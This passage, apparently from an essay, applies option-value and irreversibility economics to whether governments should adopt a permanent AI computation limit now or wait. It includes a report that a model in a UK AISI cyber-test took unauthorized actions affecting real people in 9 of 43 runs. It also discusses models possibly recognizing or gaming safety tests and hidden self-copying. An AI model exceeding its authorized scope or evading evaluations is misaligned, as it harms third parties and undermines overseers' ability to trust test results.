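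Fisher was partly right, however. In *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (2004), Aslaksen and Synnestvedt argued that each side had considered only part of the problem. The two values can be equal when someone who expected to learn nothing would still wait, as in the 30 percent row above, where both are 30. When that person would act immediately, Dixit and Pindyck's value is smaller. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) reports that Fisher conceded the point in a 2005 reply.

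Dixit and Pindyck's value can also be the larger of the two. Suppose that imposing the limit in a hurry, on hardware not designed for it, would lose 50 units in the first period instead of gaining 10. Binding now would be worth −10, so governments that had to choose between binding now and never binding would choose never and get 0. The freedom to wait would be worth 70, but the quasi-option value would still be 30. The other 40 comes from being able to impose the limit later, without the disruption of rushing.

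Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the running example, governments that have ruled out binding today would gain 30 from finding out whether the limit is sound. Governments still free to bind today would gain only 20, because without the prospect of information they would bind and get 50 rather than wait and get 40.

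The labels are still confusing because studies use them differently. The OECD chapter uses "quasi-option value" for what Dixit and Pindyck call option value, the difference between the value of waiting and the better of the two immediate choices. Readers who take an "option value" figure from one study and use it in another study's decision rule may get the wrong answer. In Dixit and Pindyck's example of a $1,600 factory, the expected profit is $773 from waiting and $600 from building now, so their option value is $173. A firm that postponed building and learned nothing would expect $545, so the quasi-option value, measured against that figure, is about $227.

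The 2015 finance paper recommends giving up quasi-option value for practical work. Quasi-option value ignores what a project would earn today. An analyst can correct this by adding simple option value, but the result is then a comparison of waiting with acting now, which Dixit and Pindyck's value gives directly. Traeger agrees that their value gives the simpler decision rule, but thinks the other two give more information about the trade-offs. For a permanent rule on AI, that extra detail seems worth having. If the governments keep the power to impose the limit but learn nothing, waiting is worth 40 and they should have bound at once. If they lose that power, waiting is worth nothing, however much they learn. The Dixit-Pindyck value of 20 does not show either danger.

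### A threshold for choices that stay open

A two-period model allows people to act on only two dates, but a firm can often invest whenever it likes. Dixit and Pindyck's best-known formula covers this case and gives the value a project must reach before the firm should invest. McDonald and Siegel had already solved the problem in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982).

Let I be the cost of the project, which the firm can never recover, and W what the completed project would be worth today. The firm can observe W, but it changes at random. Over a very short time dt it changes by

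dW = αW dt + σW dz.

Here α is the expected growth rate of W, and dz is a random shock with an average of zero and a variance of dt. The volatility, σ, is roughly the standard deviation of W's percentage change over a year. The interest rate on a safe investment is r. The payout rate, δ, is the income the completed project yields each year as a share of its value, like the dividend on a stock. The firm goes without this income while it waits.

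Pindyck shows that the option to invest is worth aW^β, where a is a constant and

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²).

Two conditions determine the threshold, W\*. When W reaches it, the option must be worth exactly what the firm would gain by investing, W\* − I. The two must also be rising at the same rate as W increases, since otherwise the firm could do better with a slightly different threshold. Together these conditions give

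W\* = I × β/(β − 1).

With an interest rate of 4 percent, a payout rate of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, r − δ is zero and σ² is 0.04. Then β is ½ + √(¼ + 2), which equals 2, and W\* is twice I, so the firm should not invest until the project is worth double its cost. Investing today in a project that costs $1 million and is worth $1.5 million would make a profit of $500,000, but it would give up the option to invest, which is worth $562,500.

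The threshold is sensitive to these inputs. Raising the volatility to 30 percent lifts it to about 2.8 times the cost. Raising the payout rate to 8 percent, with volatility back at 20 percent, lowers it to about 1.4 times. If the payout rate were extremely high, the firm would forgo so much income by waiting that the threshold would fall to the cost, and the ordinary rule would be right. At a payout rate of zero, the firm would never invest. For a permanent constraint, the payout is the protection it provides each year, so the more it protects people from the start, the weaker the case for delay. The first-period benefit has the same effect in the running example.

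The formula is a useful warning that a small positive net benefit may be far from enough, but it suits an oil lease or a copper mine much better than a one-off rule on AI. One problem is that W can fall toward zero but never below it, whereas a flawed rule has negative value. Treating the expected harm as the rule's cost does not solve this. For the computation limit, the expected good from binding now is 80 and the expected harm is 30. The ratio of about 2.7 passes the "twice its cost" test, yet the two-period calculation shows that the governments should wait. With a first-period benefit of 10, binding now is the better choice only if the ratio exceeds 10.

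The kind of uncertainty also differs. The firm always knows what its project is worth today, but new shocks keep arriving and the future never becomes any clearer. Whether a rule on AI is sound may already be largely settled, but nobody knows the answer. A good experiment, or the failure of a similar rule elsewhere, might answer much of the question at once. The two-period model can represent that kind of discovery directly.

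The inputs are also hard to find. An oil company can estimate volatility from market prices, and the standard derivation assumes that some traded asset, or combination of assets, rises and falls exactly with the project. Without one, Pindyck notes, the analyst cannot derive the correct discount rate from theory without making restrictive assumptions about people's preferences. No traded asset tracks the value of a limit on AI training. The formula also assumes that the option lasts forever at an unchanged cost, but an international agreement to impose a limit may be possible for only a few years.

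The two-period version is limited too, because it assumes that all the uncertainty disappears after the first period. Pindyck calls this unrealistic and points out that one can add more periods, though the algebra gets messier. But the two-period version needs only three inputs: the chance that the rule is sound, the good or harm it would eventually do, and the benefit of starting early. People will disagree about all three, but they can see what they disagree about.

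### Where the calculation goes wrong

The most common error is to compare acting now only with never acting. An analyst who does this gets a net present value of 50 for the computation limit and recommends binding at once. The comparison is correct if the choice cannot wait. Pindyck mentions a firm whose competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one, and a patent that is about to expire. A chip design that manufacturers are about to finalize might be similar. But supporters of a rule should have to give evidence that the choice cannot wait, because they have an obvious motive for claiming so. In the running example, that claim alone changes the answer from waiting to binding.

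An analyst who has heard of quasi-option value may make a subtler version of this mistake. They may compare the net present value of 50 with the quasi-option value of 30 and conclude that the governments should bind, but this leaves out the simple option value of 40.

The opposite error is to count the value of waiting twice. Suppose the first-period benefit is 40 rather than 10. Binding now is then worth 80 and waiting with learning is worth 70, so the governments should bind. But someone who thinks of quasi-option value as an extra benefit might add its 30 to the 70, get 100, and recommend waiting. The 70 already includes the gain from learning, because it is calculated on the assumption that the governments will drop a flawed limit. Freeman and colleagues, whom the OECD chapter quotes, warn analysts not to treat quasi-option value as a separate item in a cost-benefit calculation. Someone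 who has worked out the best plan for each possible discovery does not need to calculate it.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites Adner and Levinthal's view that a real option requires limited losses, a credible right to act later, and a real decision at that point, so not every delay qualifies. Governments that put off the computation limit without keeping the means to impose it, or without ever returning to the question, should not count on the 70 units in the table. They have chosen never to bind, which is worth 0, and would have done better to bind now.

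## Estimating what will be learned during the delay

In the running example, waiting was worth 70 because governments were certain to find out whether the computation limit was sound. Real research may give the wrong answer, or resolve a question that doesn't affect the decision. Delay has quasi-option value only if it brings evidence that could change what governments do. To judge whether waiting is worthwhile, they therefore have to estimate how much they will learn and how reliable the evidence will be.

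### Reviews that make mistakes

Suppose governments spend the delay on a review. A sound limit always passes it, but a flawed limit also passes one time in five. There is then a 6 percent chance (0.3 × 0.2) that they adopt a flawed limit, and waiting is worth

0.7 × 100 − 0.06 × 100 = 64.

Waiting for the review is worth 64 and waiting without learning is still worth 40, so quasi-option value falls from 30 to 24. Governments should still wait, because binding now is worth only 50. A limit that passes the review has a 92 percent chance of being sound, up from 70 percent beforehand. If the review's only fault is that it passes some flawed limits, it would have to pass two-thirds of all flawed limits before binding now became equally good.

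Rejecting sound limits does more harm, because governments think the limit is probably sound. If the review also rejects one in five sound limits, governments lose another 14 units, and waiting is no better than binding now.

| Review | Flawed limits that pass | Sound limits that fail | Value of waiting | QOV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 70 | 30 |
| Too lenient | 20% | 0% | 64 | 24 |
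| Wrong in both directions | 20% | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| None | – | – | 40 | 0 |

If the review still passed a fifth of flawed limits but failed more than about 34 percent of sound ones, a limit that failed would be more likely sound than flawed. Governments should then adopt the limit whatever the result. The review would provide some evidence about whether the limit was sound, but it would be worth nothing to governments because it could not change their decision.

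### Wording, danger and values

A computation limit might be flawed because it is badly written, because AI is less dangerous than its drafters believed, or because they were wrong about what matters. People learn about these three problems from different sources and at very different speeds.

Mistakes in the wording are usually the quickest to find. Engineers can try to get around the limit, for instance by splitting one large training run into several small ones, and they can check which harmless projects it would block. This might take months, but AI systems that write proofs can speed up one part of the work, checking whether hardware obeys the rule as written. Some mistakes take longer to appear, because a limit that passes every test this year may become too high as training methods improve.

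The danger from unrestricted AI is harder to study because it keeps changing. Researchers can test current models, investigate incidents and look for patterns in how models behave as they become more capable. But a finding about one model may not apply to its successor, so the evidence goes out of date while governments deliberate. Governments that wait longer could therefore learn more about AI in general without learning more about the systems they have to regulate.

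Questions about values take the longest to resolve, and research may never settle some of them, such as how much medical progress people should give up to make a catastrophe slightly less likely, or how much weight future generations should get. Experiments can show what people would lose under a limit, but not whether the limit is worth that loss. People do change their minds about such questions through argument and through living with the results, but often over decades. A change of mind is also weaker evidence of a mistake than a failed test is, because propaganda can change people's values just as good arguments can.

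The value of waiting depends on which doubts the delay resolves. Suppose the 30 percent chance of a flawed limit consists of 10 percent for bad wording, 10 percent for overestimating the danger of AI, and 10 percent for mistaken values. If the delay settles only the wording, governments will still adopt a flawed limit 20 percent of the time, and waiting is worth 70 − 20 = 50, the same as binding now. If they also learn how dangerous AI is, waiting is worth 60. So even a flawless technical review may not justify the delay. Anyone who recommends waiting should be able to say which doubt it will resolve.

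### How good the evidence on danger is

Developers already publish assessments of how dangerous their models are. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment (aims that conflict with what the company intends) across their behavior. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and tests of the models themselves.

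Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI, examined that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

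That last doubt is the most serious one for governments that plan to wait. If a test gives a low-risk result whether the risk is low or high, the result should hardly change anyone's mind. Governments that trusted it anyway might conclude that AI was safe and drop a sound limit, which is the worse of the two mistakes in the running example. And if the models were safe mainly because they couldn't do much, the result stops being reassuring as they improve. Anthropic's report acknowledges that dangerous abilities or tendencies could appear suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company thinks.

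The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included examples missing from the public one, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Better access did not remove the uncertainty. METR later used extensive private data to study how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the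 private evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance. So governments may disagree about the danger even after experts have seen the data, and the public may be unable to judge which experts are right.

The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks access alone would not solve the problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. Training may simply have taught models to do well on the tests. For now, governments should not assume they will learn nearly as much from a year's delay as from the perfect review in the table. They might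 do better to spend part of the delay improving the tests.

### Learning that comes with time

How long to wait also depends on where the evidence comes from. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that it comes with time. In the paper's model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, whose productivity grows faster. If the new technology leads to a disaster, it does lasting damage wherever people still use it, and some sectors will be unable to switch back.

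Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. Let μ be the probability that it is, and let λ be the rate at which it would arrive if so. Each year without one makes people somewhat more confident that there will never be one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance of disaster and set λ at 0.05, so that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The chance of disaster, μ, falls to about 13 percent after 10 years without one, 8 percent after 20, and 3 percent after 40.

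A sector should adopt the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Q_O and Q_N are the productivity of the old and new technologies, and g_O and g_N are their growth rates. The discount rate is ρ, α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, δ is the damage it does there after a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The left side of the formula is the extra output from adopting today, and the right side is the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology when disaster strikes. As μ falls, the right side shrinks, so the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt first and the others later.

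In their numerical example, the discount rate is 4 percent, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The last sectors should adopt the new technology after about 40 years if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and after almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

A few of the safest sectors should adopt a faster-growing technology sooner than a slower-growing one, but under the formula only about 14 percent of sectors use the faster-growing technology by year 30, compared with 29 percent for the slower one. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, so being stuck with it becomes more harmful. Rapid growth also makes the distant future a larger share of the total benefit, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Both effects depend on the assumption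 that a disaster would do more harm than the technology does good.

The speed of learning makes a large difference. If a disaster would typically arrive within 5 years instead of 20, with nothing else changed, every sector would be using the slower-growing technology after about 21 years under the same formula. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that all these numbers are hugely uncertain, and for the starting probability they simply doubled the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

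Their model supports restricting AI at first and relaxing the restrictions as evidence of safety accumulates. One policy they propose is to keep the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a stated date and let the others use it freely. Every sector should eventually adopt the technology if no disaster happens, so the model does not support a permanent ban. The same reasoning can apply to a permanent constraint, which governments would impose in a few areas first and extend as they became more confident. But if evidence came with time alone, governments would not need to try the constraint out to learn about it.

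### Learning that comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only when people use the technology. Gans has two periods. AI brings a benefit b for each unit of adoption, and if it is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The probability that it is harmful is again μ. If it is, the chance of finding out in the first period equals x, the share of possible uses in which people have adopted it. If no harm appears, the probability falls to

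μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + (1 − μ)].

With no adoption, x is zero and nobody learns anything. With full adoption, everyone knows the answer by the second period.

Suppose first that society can withdraw AI if it proves harmful. If society could learn nothing, it should adopt AI only if μ is below b/d. When use brings evidence, it should adopt AI fully whenever

μ ≤ (1 + β)b / (d + βb),

where β is the weight that society gives to the second period. (Gans's manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs it sets out lead to a plus.) If b is 1, d is 4 and β is 0.9, the highest acceptable probability of harm rises from 25 percent to about 39 percent. Society accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether it can safely use AI in the second.

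If adoption is irreversible, the effect of learning from use depends on how likely people already think harm is. With the same numbers, a society that puts the chance of harm at 20 percent would adopt AI everywhere if it expected to learn nothing. If it can learn from use, it should adopt AI in only about 69 percent of uses and wait on the rest until it knows more. A society that puts the chance at 26 percent would reject AI altogether if it expected to learn nothing, but if it can learn from use, it should adopt AI in about 47 percent of uses because the evidence is worth the risk. Learning in the lab never gives a society a reason to adopt sooner.

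Which assumption is more realistic depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for medicines and building materials, which behave much the same after release, but less well when people respond to the technology. A social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once everyone uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk.

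Testing an AI's most dangerous abilities can mean using them. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The institute gave the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. The test revealed something important about the model, but only by letting it do some of the harm that the institute wanted to understand. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

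Gans's case for faster adoption therefore applies to harms that society can notice and correct, such as job losses or misinformation. Waiting for an irreversible catastrophe to learn about it would be reckless, and some catastrophes would become apparent only when it was too late to withdraw the system.

### Trying out a constraint

Gans's reasoning applies to rules as well as to technologies. Governments may discover the drawbacks of a computation limit only by enforcing it. Once it is in force, developers will find loopholes nobody thought of, and researchers will complain about harmless projects they had to abandon. If enforcement is the only way to discover these drawbacks, governments that merely wait will learn little, and the figure of 40 for waiting without learning is closer to the truth than 70. They would learn more by imposing the limit in a form they can repeal.

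In the model in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, such a trial is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of what it teaches exceeds its cost. If desk research alone would give governments the lenient review in the table, and a trial would expose every flawed limit, the trial would add 6 units to the value of waiting. They should run it if it costs less than 6 units, after subtracting the value of any protection it gives in the meantime. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* also warns that a small start is useful only if the lessons carry over to the full system. For example, a limit that binds two cooperative companies for six months reveals little about how hostile governments would evade such a limit over twenty years.

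Unlike a trial of a technology, a trial of a limit teaches governments less about the danger than about the limit's wording and cost. While the limit is in force, nobody trains the models it forbids, so nobody finds out how dangerous they would have been. If no disaster happens, governments can't tell whether the limit prevented one or there was never any danger. Limiting only some developers would preserve a comparison but leave some of the danger. Governments could instead allow a few larger models to be trained and studied under tight security, though the UK incident shows how difficult it is to contain such tests.

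### When better information favors less caution

Epstein (1980) proved in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that when a choice is all-or-nothing, expecting to learn more always favors keeping options open. As in Traeger's model, later information can raise the value of waiting but not the value of committing. Expecting better information can therefore lead people to wait when they would otherwise have committed, but never the reverse. Governments face this kind of choice when they must adopt a permanent constraint either in full or not at all.

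Most policies, however, are a matter of degree. Governments also have to decide how strict an interim limit should be, or how much AI development to allow while they wait. Epstein found a general condition for such choices. Let x be today's choice, and let J(x, p) be the best result people can expect later, given x and the probabilities p they then assign to the possible facts. J_x is the rate at which J rises as x increases.

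- If J_x is convex in p (its graph curves upward, like a bowl), better information makes a higher x optimal, or leaves x unchanged.
- If J_x is concave in p (its graph curves downward), better information makes a lower x optimal, or leaves x unchanged.
- If J_x is neither, the effect can go either way, depending on the information.

In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can pave over farmland to build highways but can never turn a highway back into a farm. If x is the amount of farmland left intact, J_x is convex, so a planner who expects better information should pave less today. But when Epstein applied the condition to a household deciding how much of its wealth to spend, the effect of expecting better information was ambiguous, even though the household can't get back money it has spent.

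The prospect of learning can also push climate policy in either direction, since acting and waiting may both be irreversible. Kolstad's *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996) pointed out that people who expect to learn more may want to emit less today, but may also want to spend less on pollution controls. Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) used a numerical model of the climate and the economy, and found no significant effect from the accumulation of gases and a small one from the sunk cost of controls. If anything, the prospect of learning therefore favored weaker controls at first. The results also suggested that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one because it might encourage flexibility.

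The effect of accumulated gases is weak because being unable to remove them matters only if people will one day want emissions below zero. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), who make this point in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, thought that unlikely. If people only want to cut emissions sharply, they can still do so, although the cuts may be painful. An irreversible step is a reason for caution only if there is a real chance that people will want to reverse it.

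Gollier and his colleagues then asked whether the prospect of better science should make society more careful today even if it can always adjust later. In their model, people consume a product that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on the total consumed over two periods. The prospect of better information makes people more willing to consume now, because they will be able to manage the risk more efficiently later and so will be better off. But their later consumption will also depend on what they learn, and this extra uncertainty is a reason to consume less now.

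The balance depends on people's attitudes to risk. If v is the utility they get from consumption in the second period, and primes mark its successive derivatives, their aversion to risk is A = −v″/v′. Their prudence, which measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier, is P = −v‴/v″. Better information justifies consuming less of the product today only if

P ≥ 2A,

that is, if prudence is at least twice risk aversion. This is also sufficient if the risk is small, if the damage can take only two values, or if v belongs to a standard family of utility functions. In the common case where people's aversion to risking a given share of their wealth is the same however rich they are, the condition holds only if that relative risk aversion is no more than 1. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel out. Published estimates range from 0.1 to 100.

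In a numerical example with a relative risk aversion of 0.5, moving from no information to a moderately reliable signal cuts the best level of consumption today from 10 to 4. The best level falls below 2 if people also cannot undo past consumption. With a relative risk aversion of 2, better information raises consumption when people can adjust freely, but irreversibility lowers it, so the overall effect is ambiguous.

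Gollier and colleagues' result concerns how much risk to take while waiting, so it doesn't overturn Epstein's result about all-or-nothing commitments. Governments that expect AI safety research to improve have a stronger reason to postpone a permanent limit, but they can't infer from that expectation alone whether their interim limit should be strict or lenient. A developer might argue for lenient rules today because scientists will understand the risks better in five years, and a campaigner might argue for strict rules for the same reason. Both arguments depend on an assumption about how much risk people are willing to bear.

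## Adding catastrophic risk on both sides

So far the running example has assumed that nothing irreparable happens while governments wait. But an AI system trained during the delay could cause a catastrophe, and the results of the governments' review would then be useless. The good news principle does not cover this case, because it assumes that a late decision still works.

### A catastrophe during the delay

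Let h be the hazard during the delay, and let L be the cost of the catastrophe in the same units as before. Suppose that binding now would remove the hazard completely. Governments that wait get their 70 units only if no catastrophe happens, and they lose L if one does, so waiting is worth

70(1 − h) − hL.

Binding now is still worth 50. It is the better choice when

h > 20 / (70 + L).

The 20 is the advantage of waiting when there is no hazard, and 70 + L is what governments that waited would lose in a catastrophe. If L is 100, meaning a catastrophe does as much harm as a sound limit does good, governments should bind now if the hazard exceeds 11.8 percent. That threshold falls to 1.9 percent if L is 1,000 and to 0.2 percent if L is 10,000.

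The amount of good a sound limit would do made no difference before, but now a larger amount is a stronger reason to hurry, because governments that wait might never get it. When L is 1,000, raising that amount from 100 to 1,000 units lowers the threshold from 1.9 to 1.2 percent.

A poor review also lowers the hazard above which governments should bind now. The lenient review passes one flawed limit in five, which reduced the value of waiting from 70 to 64. With L at 1,000, the threshold is then 1.3 percent. Waiting for the review that errs in both directions was only as good as binding now, so any hazard is a reason not to wait for it.

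The formula assumes the hazard is unrelated to whether the limit is sound, although a limit is more likely to be sound if AI is dangerous. This simplification makes little difference. If a catastrophe could happen only where the limit was sound, it would always destroy 100 units of future good instead of 70 on average, and the threshold would be 20/(100 + L). With L at 1,000, that is 1.8 percent instead of 1.9.

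Governments will probably be unsure of the hazard too, but they can average their advisers' estimates. If half of a government's advisers put the hazard at 0.1 percent and the other half at 10 percent, and the government trusts both groups equally, it should use about 5 percent. Treating the hazard as zero because the experts disagree would be a mistake.

### When a flawed rule is also a catastrophe

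These thresholds let the harm from AI grow while the harm from a flawed limit stays at 100, which is unfair to waiting. A permanent limit might block research that people later needed to stop a pandemic. It might also give whoever controls the enforcing hardware a hold on power that nobody could break. Let F be the cost of locking in a flawed limit forever. Binding now is then worth 80 − 0.3F, and it is better than waiting when

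h > (0.3F − 10) / (70 + L).

The table gives the hazard above which governments should bind now. "Never" means they should wait even if a catastrophe during the delay were certain, because the expected harm from a flawed limit would be worse.

| Cost of a flawed limit (F) | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | Never | 27.1% | 2.9% |
| 10,000 | Never | Never | 29.7% |

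When the two losses are equal and grow together, the threshold rises from 11.8 percent to 27.1 and then 29.7, approaching 30 percent, which is the chance that the limit is flawed. With losses this large, the ordinary gains of 10 and 70 units hardly matter. Binding now has an expected loss of about 0.3F and waiting has one of about hL, so if F and L are equal they cancel, and governments should avoid the more likely mistake. If a flawed permanent rule could be just as ruinous, the fact that human survival is at stake is not enough reason to adopt one.

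Most flawed limits would not be catastrophic, however. If only one flawed limit in ten would do 1,000 units of harm and the rest would do 100, as before, the expected harm from binding now would be 57 units. With L at 1,000, the threshold would then be 4.4 percent instead of 27.1. So governments need to estimate the chance of a catastrophic flaw separately from the chance of any flaw at all.

Waiting does not fully protect governments against such a flaw. With both losses at 1,000 units, the lenient review would still leave a 6 percent chance of adopting a flawed limit, and the threshold would fall from 27.1 to 22.8 percent. If the loss from a flawed limit exceeded about 1,170 units, governments should reject even a limit that had passed this review, despite a 92 percent chance that it was sound.

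### Rules that remove part of the hazard

A limit on new training would leave existing models in use, and developers outside its reach might keep racing to build larger ones. Let s be the share of the hazard that binding now would remove. Governments that bind still face a hazard of (1 − s)h. If a flawed limit costs 100 again, and the early benefit of 10 arrives before any catastrophe, binding now is worth

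50 − (1 − s)h(40 + L),

and it is better than waiting when

h > 20 / (30 + s(40 + L)).

With L at 1,000, the threshold for adopting the limit now is 3.6 percent if the limit removes half of the hazard and 14.9 percent if it removes a tenth. If a flawed limit would also cause a loss of 1,000, the threshold for a limit that removes half of the hazard rises to 42 percent.

A revisable limit may remove as much of the hazard during the delay as a permanent one would. If so, the hazard is a reason to have some limit now, but not to make it permanent.

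### From a stated risk to a hazard

People usually state the risk from AI over a long period, whereas the formulas need the risk during the delay. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter, *AISN #81*, that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. If P is the risk over n years and the yearly hazard is constant, the hazard during a delay of t years is

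h = 1 − (1 − P)^(t/n).

A 10 percent risk over ten years is equivalent to about 1 percent over one year, 2.1 percent over two and 5.1 percent over five. These are minimums, since Hubinger's figure was "above" 10 percent. If L is 1,000, the loss from a flawed limit is 100, and the limit would remove the whole risk, even a two-year delay is slightly too dangerous. If the loss from a flawed limit were also 1,000, governments could wait about 30 years.

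But the risk is probably not spread evenly over the decade. Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk, as METR did for the July models, so most of the danger presumably comes later. Suppose the hazard doubles every year and still adds up to 10 percent over the decade. A two-year delay could then be quite safe now but reckless late in the decade, because the risk would be only about 0.03 percent for the first two years together but 7.6 percent for the last two.

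These estimates also rest on judgment. AI has never caused an extinction, so forecasters have no past cases to count. They have to combine evidence about how present models behave with guesses about how capable later ones will be, whether they will have dangerous aims, and how well people will respond. Another equally well-informed forecaster might put the risk at 0.5 percent, and ten years without a catastrophe would hardly settle which of them was right. It is more useful to ask whether the decision changes within the range of estimates that serious people defend. With L at 10,000 and an ordinary flawed limit, for example, binding now is better than waiting with no protection whether the two-year hazard is 0.5 percent or 5 percent.

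Only the part of the risk that the rule would remove counts in its favor. Suppose a computation limit would prevent a quarter of the danger, L is 1,000, and the loss from a flawed limit is 100. An evenly spread risk of 10 percent would then justify binding now only if the delay were almost seven years or longer. However, a forecast of extinction leaves out other irreversible catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship. It may also include the chance that governments will step in, in which case it understates the danger if they do nothing.

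### Catastrophes that have already begun

The harm from AI may also appear long after its cause. A model might copy itself to computers that nobody monitors and do nothing harmful for years. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) models this kind of danger. A planner gradually increases something risky, such as the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere or the number of people infected in a pandemic. Exceeding some unknown level triggers a catastrophe, which strikes only after a random delay. Until then, the planner cannot tell whether one has been triggered.

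Liski and Salanié call the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has struck yet, the "legacy of the past". Suppose that developers once took a single step that had a probability q of triggering one. If λ is the yearly rate at which a catastrophe strikes once something has triggered it, then after t quiet years the legacy is

π = q e^(−λt) / (1 − q + q e^(−λt)).

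If q is 20 percent and such a catastrophe takes ten years to strike on average, two years without one lower the legacy only to 17 percent. If it takes one year on average, they lower the legacy to about 3 percent. So two years without a catastrophe are good evidence against fast-acting dangers but poor evidence against slow ones.

The legacy can even grow during a quiet period, because developers keep taking new steps. If g is the yearly chance that these trigger a catastrophe when earlier ones have not, the definitions in the model imply that

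dπ/dt = (1 − π)(g − λπ).

With g at zero, this is the formula that Acemoglu and Lensman used, in which every year without a catastrophe is reassuring. But suppose that new models bring a 3 percent chance each year of triggering a catastrophe, which strikes ten years later on average. There is a 90 percent chance that nothing will have happened after ten years. If nothing has happened by then, there is still an 18 percent chance that a catastrophe is on its way, and this rises toward 30 percent if developers continue at the same pace. People who took the quiet decade as proof of safety would have grown more confident while the risk was rising.

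Governments can make the same mistake when they estimate h. With these numbers, the chance that a catastrophe strikes during a two-year delay is only about 0.6 percent, below the 1.9 percent threshold for an L of 1,000. The chance that something triggers one during the delay is 5.8 percent, well above the threshold. The larger figure is the right one, because a limit adopted after two years would come too late to stop a catastrophe already triggered. That figure would exceed the threshold even if the catastrophe struck so much later that discounting reduced L by a third.

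It might seem obvious that a larger legacy calls for more caution, but in the model it sometimes calls for less. Let D be the damage from the catastrophe, and let D′ be the extra damage it does for each additional unit of the risky activity when it strikes. Let ν be the chance that one more unit triggers a catastrophe if none is under way, and r the discount rate. In the case where the planner increases the activity steadily and then stops, the right place to stop is where the gain from one more unit equals

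λ/(λ + r) × [(1 − π)νD + πD′].

If no catastrophe is under way, one more unit might trigger one, with expected damage νD. If one is already under way, another unit can only make it worse, adding damage D′. A larger legacy gives more weight to D′, so it is a reason for more caution if D′ is larger than νD and for less if D′ is smaller. Equivalently, the planner should compare the level at which to stop if no catastrophe had been triggered with the level to aim for if one had. If the second level is lower, cutting back is worthwhile because it limits the damage.

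Liski and Salanié illustrate both cases with simulations of a pandemic that might cause the health system to collapse. A planner who cares mostly about the economy lets infections rise to enjoy normal economic activity while it lasts, and allows more infections if the legacy is large. A planner who cares mostly about preventing deaths imposes a complete lockdown at first. As time passes without a collapse, this planner relaxes the lockdown and eventually lets infections return to their original level. A larger legacy makes the lockdown longer. The fatalism can become extreme in a version about carbon emissions, where the best policy is to emit as much as possible forever if the legacy is above a critical level and cutting emissions would do little to limit the damage.

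For AI, the answer depends on the kind of catastrophe. If hidden copies of a model were going to attack power grids and hospitals, the damage would be greater the more those services relied on AI, so cutting back would help. Extinction would be equally bad however widely people had used AI beforehand, which favors the fatalistic view. Even so, with D′ at zero, a legacy of 18 percent reduces the expected harm from another risky step by only 18 percent, so "it is too late to worry" is a good argument only for someone who is nearly certain that the catastrophe has begun.

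The cautious policy in the model also depends on being able to change course, because the planner restricts the activity sharply and then relaxes the restriction as the danger fades. A permanent constraint would rule out that relaxation.

### Losses too large to estimate

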